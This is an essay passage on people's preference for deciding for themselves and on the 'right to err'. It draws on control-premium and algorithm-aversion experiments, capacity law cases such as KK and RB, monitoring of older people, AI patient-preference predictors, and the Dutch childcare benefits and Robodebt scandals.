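In a hypothetical example, a principal has a 60% chance of success if she keeps the decision, and she hands it over only if the agent's effort gives at least a 75% chance. Setting that minimum implies that she finds keeping control at 60% and handing over at 75% equally good. She is later offered the same two situations as lotteries, which differ only in that she has no decision to keep or hand over. She values the first lottery at 100 points and the second at 117, so keeping the decision must have been worth 17 points to her.

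The principal's dislike of risk and her concern for the other player affect both stages alike, so they cancel out. She can't be overconfident either, because the chances are stated. A principal who misunderstood the rules could still distort the result, for instance by setting a high minimum out of a habit of haggling, which would make her seem to value control.

On average, principals valued the lottery from handing over the decision 16.7% more than the one from keeping control, and a large majority put some value on deciding. The premium was larger when more money was at stake and when the two players' interests were closer. The second result is odd if people keep control mainly to protect themselves from a rival.

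Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, studied why people value making their own decisions. They ran experiments in France and Japan, some of which replaced the human agent with a computer program, and distinguished the desires for independence from others, power over others and self-reliance. People in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. A person can satisfy the other two motives by handing her decisions to a machine, since no one else then rules her, but delegating to AI would frustrate her desire for self-reliance.

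### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave participants a simpler choice. Each could bet that she would answer one quiz question correctly or that her partner would answer a different one correctly. If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates of the odds would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

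The design separates a taste for control from overconfidence by asking for the estimates first. According to a 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues, participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer. They learned only afterward that they would be choosing between bets, each worth $20. While they chose, the screen showed their estimates but not the questions. Any overconfidence was therefore already included in the estimates they saw. A participant who had given herself a 50% chance and her partner 55% would, by her own estimates, give up an expected $1 (5% of $20) if she bet on herself.

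In the working paper, participants who saw their estimates bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, although this was the better bet by those estimates only 56.3% of the time. With accurate beliefs and no preference for control, they would have done so 50% of the time. Overconfidence therefore explains about two-thirds of the excess, and the control premium explains the rest. Another 22 people, who chose by looking at the questions and never gave estimates, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, the same rate as in the published summary. Owens and colleagues suspect that people are more reluctant to go against the odds when they are displayed. But people who have never worked out the odds may also be more overconfident, so the smaller gap among those who saw their estimates is a cleaner measure of the control premium.

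Participants mostly paid for control when it cost them little. When their two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, 12 points more than the estimates justified. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. By a cautious count, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices fitted a consistent rule paid nothing for control, 18 paid something, and 6 gave up money to avoid relying on themselves.

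The true premium may be larger, because a taste for control can also distort the estimates. Researchers often reward honest estimates by giving participants either a bet on their own answer or a lottery with known odds, depending on the estimate. Anyone who enjoys betting on herself then has a reason to overstate her chances. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that participants overstated their chances by 18%, and that at least 68% of what is usually taken for overconfidence was deliberate. A woman who privately thinks her chance is 40% would report about 47%. If her partner's chance is 45% and she bets on herself, she appears to be choosing the better odds, but she knowingly accepts a chance of winning that she believes is 5 percentage points lower.

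### Algorithms that people can adjust

Many people reject an algorithm even when it forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance in *Algorithm Aversion* and traced it to distrust. People who had seen an algorithm make a mistake lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake, and they avoided it even after watching it outperform the human. Most people who had not seen it perform were happy to use it.

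The same researchers then tried letting people change the algorithm's answers. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to use its forecasts unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

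A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how far they could move the forecasts:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used it. An adjustment of two percentiles is trivial when the model misses by 17.5 percentiles, so they can't have been counting on correcting its worst mistakes. They seem to have wanted some part in the result and to have cared little how large it was. The preference wasn't specific to algorithms, since people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could change them. *Don't patronize me!*, an experimental study, proposes that people have a preference for authorship,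 which would explain both this behaviour and the premiums that Bartling and Owens measured.

Where the algorithm is better, this is useful, because a hospital could get its doctors to accept a more accurate forecast by letting them adjust it slightly. But a company can also satisfy people's wish for control without giving them much. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model were more satisfied, thought more highly of it and were more likely to use an algorithm again. A slider that moves the answer by 2% hardly gives people a real occasion to choose otherwise, which is what step 2 of the argument about error concerns.

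### Delegation to current AI

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, tried to separate dislike of AI from dislike of delegating. They let the same people delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be largely a reluctance to delegate decisions at all.

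An earlier paper by the same pair, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, measures this reluctance in money. Participants work down a menu on which the payment for ceding control to an algorithm changes from line to line, and the line where they switch shows how much they must be paid to cede it. Participants were more willing to rely on the algorithm when they had information about its accuracy, at least at some payment levels, so part of the amount they required was evidently due to not knowing how good the algorithm was.

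People may also accept extra effort to decide for themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants in a negotiation experiment used AI as an adviser, which recommended moves, or as a delegate, which made them. Those who preferred the adviser overwhelmingly said they wanted to stay in control, and they accepted more mental work to do so. The researchers call this a control premium, but they arrived at that interpretation afterwards and did not measure participants' need for autonomy. Some participants refused AI help because they distrusted it ("I don't trust AI bots").

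A study of choices between lotteries found much less reluctance to delegate. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a research summary, reports that most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest expected value. Clearly fewer would delegate to one that tried to make the choice they would have made, based on their past choices. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' picks as a main cause. People may find it easier to adopt a simple rule as their own than to trust a machine's guess about what they want. If so, choice engines that learn their users' tastes may meet more resistance than engines with a plain, published rule.

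### How much more accurate an AI has to be

A control premium can be converted into the lead an AI needs before someone will delegate to it. Suppose a woman can win $20 by answering a question, and she knows she is right 70% of the time on questions like it. An AI offers to answer for her. For every percentage point by which the AI is more accurate, delegating gains her 20 cents on average. She delegates once that gain exceeds her control premium, so:

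AI's required lead = control premium ÷ difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer

These are the results for the premiums in Owens and colleagues' working paper, which gives a lower and a higher estimate of the average, plus an invented person who would pay $1 to be spared the question:

| Person | Control premium | Accuracy the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| No taste for control | $0 | 70% |
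| Average participant, lower estimate | $0.62 | 73% |
| Average participant, higher estimate | $1.19 | 76% |
| Average among those who clearly paid for control | $3.02 | 85% |
| Would rather not decide | −$1.00 | 65% |

If the AI is right 74% of the time, someone with the higher average premium answers for herself and loses 80 cents on average. She isn't making a mistake, because keeping the decision is worth $1.19 to her. Once the AI is right 80% of the time, she lets it answer.

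How much better an AI must be when more money is at stake depends on whether the premium for deciding oneself grows with the stakes. Suppose the prize is $2,000. If her premium stays at $1.19, the AI needs a lead of only 0.06 percentage points. If the premium grows in proportion, to $119, the AI still needs a lead of 6 points. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium does rise with the stakes, but they tested only laboratory stakes, and nobody has run the experiment with a decision as large as a mortgage. The premiums for quiz bets also come from people who were deciding whether to rely on another person. If people give up decisions to AI more easily than to each other, as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found, the required lead would be smaller.

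On these figures, the preference for control only slows delegation. People keep deciding for themselves while they are nearly as good as the machine, but most delegate once it is much better, which may happen soon in colonoscopy or route planning. So step 1, the growing delegation of choices, can continue even though many people would rather decide.

### Decisions that people would rather not make

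Some decisions are so unpleasant that people are glad to give them up. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked people to choose between two real donations, one for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers carried out the choice for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand over the decision at no cost, some to an AI and others to another participant. They knew nothing about how either would choose.

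Among 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated the choice when they could hand it to an AI, and 6.75% did when they could hand it to a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person. When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who found the choice very difficult were more than twice as likely to delegate as those who found it very easy.

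Hüholt and Szech think that people were giving up responsibility and persuading themselves that the AI deserved it. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI the same in both cases. The difference is small, but it is consistent with people raising their opinion of AI to excuse delegating to it. Most participants still made the decision themselves.

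People apply a different standard when someone else is deciding. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries who should make ten kinds of decision, most of them involving serious risks. Strong majorities in every country preferred a human to an algorithm. None of the respondents bore the burden of deciding, which may be why the algorithm appealed to so few of them.

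People may also pay to hand off everyday tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults on how much they would pay for AI to take over various kinds of work. Respondents offered the most for support at work, with a median of $8.99 a month. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to offer something, but trust did not reliably predict how much. The amounts are hypothetical, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do.

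### From a price to a right

Willingness to pay for something shows that people want it, but doesn't establish a right to it. Airline passengers pay for window seats, but nobody thinks they have a right to one. Someone who would sell her vote for $20 has as much right to vote as someone who would refuse $20,000. The amount people will pay also depends on their wealth, so measuring rights by willingness to pay would protect the rich best.

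Control premiums matter for step 4, which weighs the errors people avoid against what they lose. Owens and colleagues point out that losing money through a mistaken belief clearly makes a person worse off, but giving up money for control may not. A critic who counts every rejected recommendation as an error therefore overstates the benefit of following advice. The correction is modest, though, because a premium of 8% to 15% could justify turning down a slightly better pension plan but would seldom justify accepting a much worse one.

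The correction applies only to people who really want control, not to someone who rejects an AI because she wrongly believes it is unreliable. Accurate information would help her. The experiments by Bartling and Owens separate these motives better than most studies of AI, where a refusal can reflect distrust, a preference for deciding, or both. But their tasks are far removed from the choices people care about. Betting on one's own quiz answer means relying on oneself, but it involves no values and teaches the participant nothing. People might pay much more to choose their own career or decide how their mother is cared for, and they might also pay more to avoid such choices.

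The experiments also do not show whether the premium lasts. Owens and colleagues observed each participant for about 80 minutes. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports on a study by Terrucha and Köbis of games in which helping others was costly. People's willingness to delegate to AI in those games varied with their experience and earnings and did not reflect a stable preference. In the lottery study, by contrast, people mostly stuck with their first decision about whether to delegate.

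If people's preference for control does fade as they use AI systems, a critic could say that it only reflected unfamiliarity, like the nervousness of early lift passengers. A defender of the right to err could answer that these people have lost something they used to value. Both accounts predict that people will give up less to decide for themselves, so observing that decline wouldn't settle the question. It would help to follow people who delegate decisions for a year and then regain control of them. If they soon valued deciding as much as before, their preference for control would have weakened only temporarily.

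## The legal right to make an unwise decision, and monitoring in care

In England and Wales, people don't have to show how much they value a decision to keep the right to make it. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers adults who may be unable to decide for themselves, for instance because of dementia or a brain injury. Under section 1(4), nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision "merely because he makes an unwise decision". This is the right to err in its first sense, a claim not to be stopped.

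Only people with capacity have this right. Under sections 2 and 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a woman may be unable to manage her investments but able to choose where to live. The law presumes that she has capacity. Anyone who claims she lacks it must prove so, and must first take all practicable steps to help her decide.

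If she does lack capacity, others decide in her best interests. They have to consider her wishes and values, and whether a less restrictive option would do, but they can overrule her. Even the person who represents her in court can argue against what she wants. In a case published by the National Archives, a man known as AM wanted to go home, as did his wife and several relatives. The Official Solicitor, acting on AM's behalf, opposed the move as contrary to his best interests.

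### Two people who wanted to leave care

A woman known as KK won the right to make the dangerous choice of returning from her nursing home to her rented bungalow. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), a barristers' summary of the case, she was 82 and had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. An independent psychiatrist and all the professionals involved believed that she lacked the capacity to make this decision. Mr Justice Baker heard her give evidence, disagreed, and ruled that the council had failed to prove that she lacked capacity.

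An important part of that case came from the log of KK's emergency call service, Lifeline, which she used 1,097 times between January and July 2011, or more than five times a day. Baker was not persuaded that calling an emergency service to talk to somebody at night shows an inability to decide where to live. He suggested written reminders or a night sitter.

Baker also found that the council had never worked out a full package of care for KK at home, so the professionals had asked her to compare the nursing home with a bungalow and little or no support. This made going home look more reckless than it had to be. She understood the main facts, including that she needed carers four times a day and would be at greater risk at night. If she fell over and died on the floor, she told the court, "then I die on the floor". Baker took this as a sign that she had weighed the danger. He warned of a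 "protection imperative", which draws professionals and judges towards the safer outcome and can lead them to mistake different priorities for an inability to think.

The professionals judged KK's choice mainly by her physical safety, which left out what being in her own home meant to her. She considered it a good choice, so the case gives some support to step 3 of the argument about error. But the ruling didn't depend on how well she would do at home.

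The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *RB v Brighton and Hove City Council* (2014). RB, who had a history of heavy drinking, had suffered a serious brain injury in an accident. He wanted to leave his care home and was likely to start drinking again if he did. The Act gives nobody the power to stop an uninjured man from drinking himself to death. But the judges upheld a finding that RB could not use or weigh the information about what drinking would do to him, so the council could keep him in the home in his best interests.

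The two cases differ in that KK weighed a risk differently from her doctors, while RB, according to the court, could not weigh it. The distinction is subtle because both might give the same answer when asked what they want. In KK's case, the experts and the judge reached opposite conclusions about her. KK was also unusually articulate, and 39 Essex Chambers remark that matters might have been very different if she had not given evidence. Someone with the same wishes who struggled for words might therefore well have stayed in the nursing home.

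### The dignity of risk

Campaigners for disabled people defended risky choices decades before the Act. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the language of its time, Perske (1972) argued that overprotection smothers people with learning disabilities, prevents them from developing and lowers them in other people's eyes.

Perske, who ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, toured services in Sweden and Denmark and concluded that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". Disabled people could become full members of a youth club in Stockholm only after learning to find their own way to its clubroom in the city centre. The club sometimes took them to a district they had never visited, then left them to get home by asking strangers and finding the right bus. In workshops he saw people with learning disabilities operating punch presses and heavy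 lathes, with the same risks as other industrial workers.

His argument combines the value of practice with the value of choosing for oneself. He asked only for a "fair and prudent share" of risk that suited what each person could do. His evidence consists of scenes from a study tour, and he gives no count of how many people got hurt or lost. Some of the training was also hidden. The Stockholm leaders might arrange to be "called away" from an outing so that the members had to cope alone, in which case the members took a risk somebody else had chosen for them.

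The idea later entered international law. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* interprets the article to mean that safeguards against undue influence must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

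This interpretation goes much further than English law. The committee rejects any test that removes people's legal capacity because they can't understand or weigh information. It argues that states apply such tests in a discriminatory way, and that the tests presume one person can assess the inner workings of another's mind. States should instead help disabled people make decisions. If, after serious efforts, nobody can find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests.

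The experts in KK's case gave some support to the committee's doubts about testing. But abolishing the test would not make RB's case easy. He presumably wanted both to drink and to stay alive and well, and anyone interpreting his will would have to decide which wish should prevail. That decision is hard to distinguish from a judgment about his best interests.

### Risks that sensors make visible

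KK's alarm recorded only the calls she made herself, but newer systems don't need the person to do anything. *I had eyes on me to help me* (Oh, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a depth sensor placed in the living rooms of older people with mild cognitive impairment. The system reduced each person to a silhouette and took up to ten days to learn their usual gait. It then raised an alert if their walking changed noticeably, because that might be an early sign of a fall.

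This kind of monitoring can remove small risks from someone's life even if nobody has decided to restrict her. Suppose a care-home resident gets up at three most mornings to make tea. Nobody knew until the home installed sensors, which now alert a carer whenever she leaves her bed. If the carer ignores an alert and the resident falls, the log will show that the carer was warned. So the carer goes in each time and suggests going back to bed, and after a few weeks the resident stops getting up. If she has capacity, she could object, but section 1(4) protects decisions and nobody has asked her to make one.

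Predictive alerts add false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 residents monitored for one night, 10 would fall without help. A system warns of 8 of these falls but also raises an alert for a tenth of the other 990 residents. Carers then respond to 107 alerts, 99 of them for someone who would not have fallen. At best they prevent 8 falls, with about 12 needless interruptions for each. That may be worthwhile, because a broken hip can end a person's independence. Many residents would probably accept the interruptions, but some would not, and the system's settings apply to all of them.

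The law on loss of liberty may not cover this. Baker ruled that the nursing home had not deprived KK of her liberty, partly because the staff used no restraint or sedation and left her door unlocked. Higher courts have revisited the legal test since then, but a carer arriving promptly and speaking kindly still doesn't look much like detention.

### What people who live with monitoring think

Oh and colleagues interviewed 30 people who lived alone and had spent a year with the sensor. Most were positive about it, and several said they felt safer because someone was watching over them. But some avoided walking around undressed or wore thick coats indoors because of the sensor, even though it captured only silhouettes. One man said that it "steps on your privacy a little".

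*The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies* (Johnson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from eight residents of two American care facilities. The residents, four of whom had dementia, had lived for 9 to 12 months with a radar sensor in the ceiling and a pendant that detected movement. One woman said the technology gave her "the freedom to age in place". A man with a progressive illness valued it because he could stay in his room as he got sicker. Another woman disliked it at first because "it has no heart", but when the interviewer asked more, she said it was there for a good reason. Several participants thought the sensors were useful only if a person came to help.

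These are the views of people who agreed to monitoring and kept it. In Oh and colleagues' Philadelphia study, staff in the participants' buildings took no part, so nobody was under pressure to act on each alert. The interviews therefore show how it feels to be watched, but provide little evidence of what happens when a care home is accountable for what it sees. In both studies, the researchers asked about people's experience and did not test whether sensors prevented falls or led people to move about less.

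*Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments*, a systematic review from February 2026, found reports of technology both supporting and undermining autonomy. Older people liked controlling lights and doors from a distance and seeing who was at the front door before deciding whether to answer. In other studies, they felt that technology was directing their daily lives. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, a study of 112 adults aged 50 and over, comfort with home sensors rose with the perceived need for them, so someone who refuses a sensor at 65 may welcome one at 80.

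Researchers could measure the effects on safety and freedom together by installing the same sensors in many care homes and sending the alerts to staff in a random half of them. After a year they could compare the two groups of homes on falls, injuries, how far residents walked, how often they went outside and how many got up at night. The data on movement matter because injuries could drop simply because residents moved less.

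### When the alternative is a locked door

Monitoring often replaces stricter limits on freedom, such as locked doors or constant supervision. According to *Association between freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents*, about 80,000 people with dementia in the Netherlands live in care facilities, and an estimated 50,000 live in closed units, which they can't leave without supervision. *Freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents with dementia*, a related Dutch study, notes that locked doors commonly frustrate residents and may be associated with agitation and isolation. A location tracker could let these residents walk in the garden or to the shops. A family carer interviewed for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* said that the alternative to a GPS bracelet would be having someone with you in everything you do.

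The same device can keep people in. *The Moral and Gender Implications of Measures Used to Modulate the Mobility*, a review of how care homes limit the movement of people with dementia, describes trackers sewn into residents' clothes to set off an alarm at a particular door. Some homes avoid locks by disguising the exit with a mural or persuading residents to wait at a fake bus stop. Whether a tracker adds to a resident's freedom depends on how staff respond when she reaches the door, so it would be sensible to agree on that response with her before anyone sews it in.

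Defenders of monitoring can also point out that a council can use a person's right to choose as an excuse for neglect. Suppose the council had sent KK home without a night sitter and cited her right to make an unwise decision. It would have saved money, and if she had died on the floor, it could have said that she had accepted the risk. That would have been true, but only some of the risk would have come from her choice to live at home, and the rest from the lack of a sitter. The Act's requirement of practicable help partly answers this objection, since it obliged the council to tell her what support she could have, but it doesn't guarantee that a council will pay for that support. A cheap sensor may then be the most that a person gets, and it could well be better than nothing.

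### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Someone in a coma can't decide about her treatment, but she may have had firm views about it that her doctors would consider unwise. American doctors usually ask her family to choose as she would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, examined how well families do this. In 16 studies, patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their relatives or other surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

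Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule that used only the patient's prognosis. It predicted that she would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On a set of mostly easier cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

Researchers have since used machine learning to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if her heart and breathing stopped. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three versions of a model based on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The versions used progressively richer information, from basic demographic data to personal preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. This is progress, but it covers only one question,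 and an error rate of about three in ten is high for a decision about whether to let someone die.

Overall accuracy also hides who gets the wrong answers. In a US survey cited by Shalowitz and colleagues, 75% of people said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Imagine 100 such patients, and compare a rule that predicts refusal for everyone with relatives who are right 68% of the time whatever the patient wanted:

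| Who predicts | Right about the 75 who would refuse | Right about the 25 who would accept | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| The relatives | 51 | 17 | 68 |

The rule is more accurate, but it fails every patient with the less common preference. A right to make unwise or unusual decisions matters most to those 25 people. Better data on individuals would help, but data on groups can mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such records could treat a group's mistrust of hospitals as one patient's wish for more treatment.

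*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a language model on a person's own emails, posts and medical records, then asking it what she would want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) replies that this model received the interview as input when it answered, which is a different method from training on years of scattered messages.

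These tools are hard to check because the patient can't say whether the prediction was right. Even if she recovers enough to answer, the illness may have changed her mind. Researchers can only test the predictions against healthy people's answers about imagined situations, which is also how they test predictions made by relatives.

### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that even a correct prediction wouldn't fully respect the patient's autonomy, because full respect requires another person to understand her reasons and take responsibility for the decision. They also doubt that relatives would overrule a tool known to be more accurate than they are, so in practice its prediction would determine the decision. They nonetheless wanted someone to test the idea, and later helped build the Swiss model.

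The worry about deference is well founded, given how readily people accept confident answers from chatbots. The claim about understanding is too broad, because it implies that a sister who guesses correctly for the wrong reasons, or who never understood her brother, also fails to respect his autonomy. Hospitals rely on such guesses every day. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, makes a related distinction between autonomy as making one's own decisions and autonomy as having decisions fit one's values. Neither a machine nor a relative can preserve the first for an unconscious patient, but a more accurate prediction better serves the second.

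Funer and Hempeler (2026) make a more convincing objection in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. When a woman writes an advance directive, a document setting out the treatment she would accept or refuse, she makes a decision. Doctors who follow it are obeying her, much as executors obey a will. A prediction is only evidence about what she would have decided. If her directive contains a refusal that looks foolish, doctors have a reason to honour it, but if a model predicts the same refusal, they may reasonably suspect that the model is wrong. Predictions therefore protect unwise choices less well than directives do. Earp and colleagues accept that a patient's own instructions come first and offer their tool for people who left none.

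Such people are common, and encouraging them to plan ahead has had mixed results. Starke and Jox say that planning makes relatives' guesses more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites research in which earlier conversations made partners less likely to say they didn't know, but not significantly more accurate. Conversations may make relatives overconfident, which is one reason to write wishes down.

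Marchegiani suggests using AI to search instead of to predict. If a patient's messages contain her views on life support, software can show the family her exact words, with the date and recipient. A personalised model will fill the gap when her messages don't contain those views, using what people in general say in a voice that sounds like hers. Searching is a better design for most cases, because a family can tell that a remark was a joke or twenty years old. It would miss preferences that show up only as a pattern across hundreds of messages that don't mention treatment, but a family would also find those inferences the hardest to check.

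Shalowitz and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people could state in an advance directive whether they wanted a relative or a predictor to decide for them. If a woman chose the predictor, following its answer would carry out her own decision. She might instead choose her husband, knowing that he would guess wrong about one time in three, because she would rather the mistake be his than the predictor's.

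## Automated government, honest mistakes and the right to a human decision

Unlike patients, who can choose in advance who will guess their wishes, parents who claimed childcare allowance in the Netherlands had no say in who judged them. Many never learned what they had done wrong.

The allowance began in 2005, and the Dutch tax authority runs it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk classification model that the authority introduced in 2013. The model scored applications by how likely they were to contain a mistake, and the scores helped determine which parents an official would check. It was self-learning, so it changed as it processed more cases. It used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. The officials who used the scores couldn't see what had produced them.

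Officials stopped payments to the parents they investigated and asked them for more proof that they qualified. When parents asked what was missing, they often got no answer.

### How a small slip became a large debt

The parents' mistakes that Amnesty International cites include a missing signature on the childcare contract and a late or incomplete parental contribution. Officials took the law to mean that parents who had not met every condition were entitled to nothing, so they had to repay the whole allowance at once.

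In a hypothetical case, a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the state covers 90% of it. A mother receives €9,000 and should pay the remaining €1,000 herself, but she pays only €900. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep 90% of the €9,900 spent on care, or €8,910, and repay €90. She would have to repay the full €9,000 under the strict rule, a hundred times as much.

*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the Dutch tax authority wrongly labelled an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and fines could double what they owed. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. As they fell behind, their fines rose from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went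 into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, though that figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" (NL Times, 2020), and the cabinet resigned a month later. The report of a second inquiry into how this happened, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), blames all three branches of government. Ministers drafted bad laws and parliament passed them. The agencies acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts knew what the policy was doing to people and failed to protect them. Together they erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, had told the inquiry that the government "applies the word fraud to anyone who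 makes a misstep" (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023).

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

The wrongful accusations began in 2012, a year before the model was introduced, though people often cite the scandal as an example of what algorithms do to citizens. Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important" part of the affair.

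The invented example helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the rule. Suppose officials check 1,000 families like the mother's. If the model chooses them, 100 turn out to have underpaid by €100, and if officials choose at random, 50 do. Under the strict rule, the model leads to €900,000 in repayments and random checks lead to €450,000. Under the proportionate rule, the model leads to €9,000. Replacing the model with random checks would therefore have halved the repayments, while changing the rule would have cut them by 99%. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if a model only selects cases, it is the rule that turns a €100 underpayment into a €9,000 repayment.

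The model played a larger part in determining who suffered. *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (NL Times, 2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to face checks. Even if every flagged family had made a mistake, this disparity would be unfair to them, because parents of Dutch descent who made the same mistakes would more often have kept their money.

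Officials also had a motive to find fraud. The tax authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, so every euro it reclaimed helped justify the operation. The second inquiry found that this encouraged agencies to look for fraud even where there was none.

The software was more directly at fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued about 470,000 people for debts. It compared benefit payments with yearly tax records and often spread a person's income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six then appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was claiming. She had made no mistake, so a right to err would be the wrong remedy because it would forgive her for an error the government made.

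### France's right to correct a first mistake

The Dutch parents lacked the right to err in its second sense, a claim not to be punished for an honest mistake. France put a version of this right into law in August 2018 as the *droit à l'erreur*.

AP-HP's *Loi du 10 août 2018* (2018), a legal note from the Paris public hospitals, explains who can use the right to err. The right protects anyone who breaks a rule for the first time or makes a factual mistake in describing her situation to a public body. The body may not fine her or withhold a benefit she is owed if she corrects the mistake, unprompted or by the deadline it gives her. The right doesn't protect people who knowingly broke the rule or committed fraud. It also doesn't cover penalties that EU law requires, penalties under a contract or from a regulator, or breaches of rules that directly protect health, safety or the environment.

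Under the right to err, a French parent who received €90 too much avoids a penalty but still has to repay the money. The same right would have spared the Dutch parents their fines, but perhaps not the repayments. If the law treats a whole €9,000 allowance as undue because €100 is missing, reclaiming it counts as collecting a debt, not as punishment. Forgiving mistakes therefore helps much less when the rule that creates the debt is disproportionate.

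French public bodies granted the right to err 455,588 times between 2019 and January 2022, according to *Développer la confiance et le droit à l'erreur* (2022), a progress report by DITP, the government's reform agency. Family benefit funds accounted for 264,365 of these, or 58%. The figures don't include refusals. Some of the same people might also have escaped a penalty before 2018, since officials could already be lenient.

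The right to err covers less than many people think. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's official defender of citizens' rights, describes the case of Monsieur B, who found a temporary job while registered as unemployed. He was no longer receiving benefits but renewed his registration each month, and he didn't realise that he had to declare the job until an adviser told him after three months. When the contract ended, he applied for unemployment benefit, which required six months of work, and the employment agency refused to count the three undeclared months. He had cost the agency nothing, but a special provision of the labour code applied instead of the right to err. The agency upheld its refusal even after the Défenseur intervened.

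### The Dutch proposals

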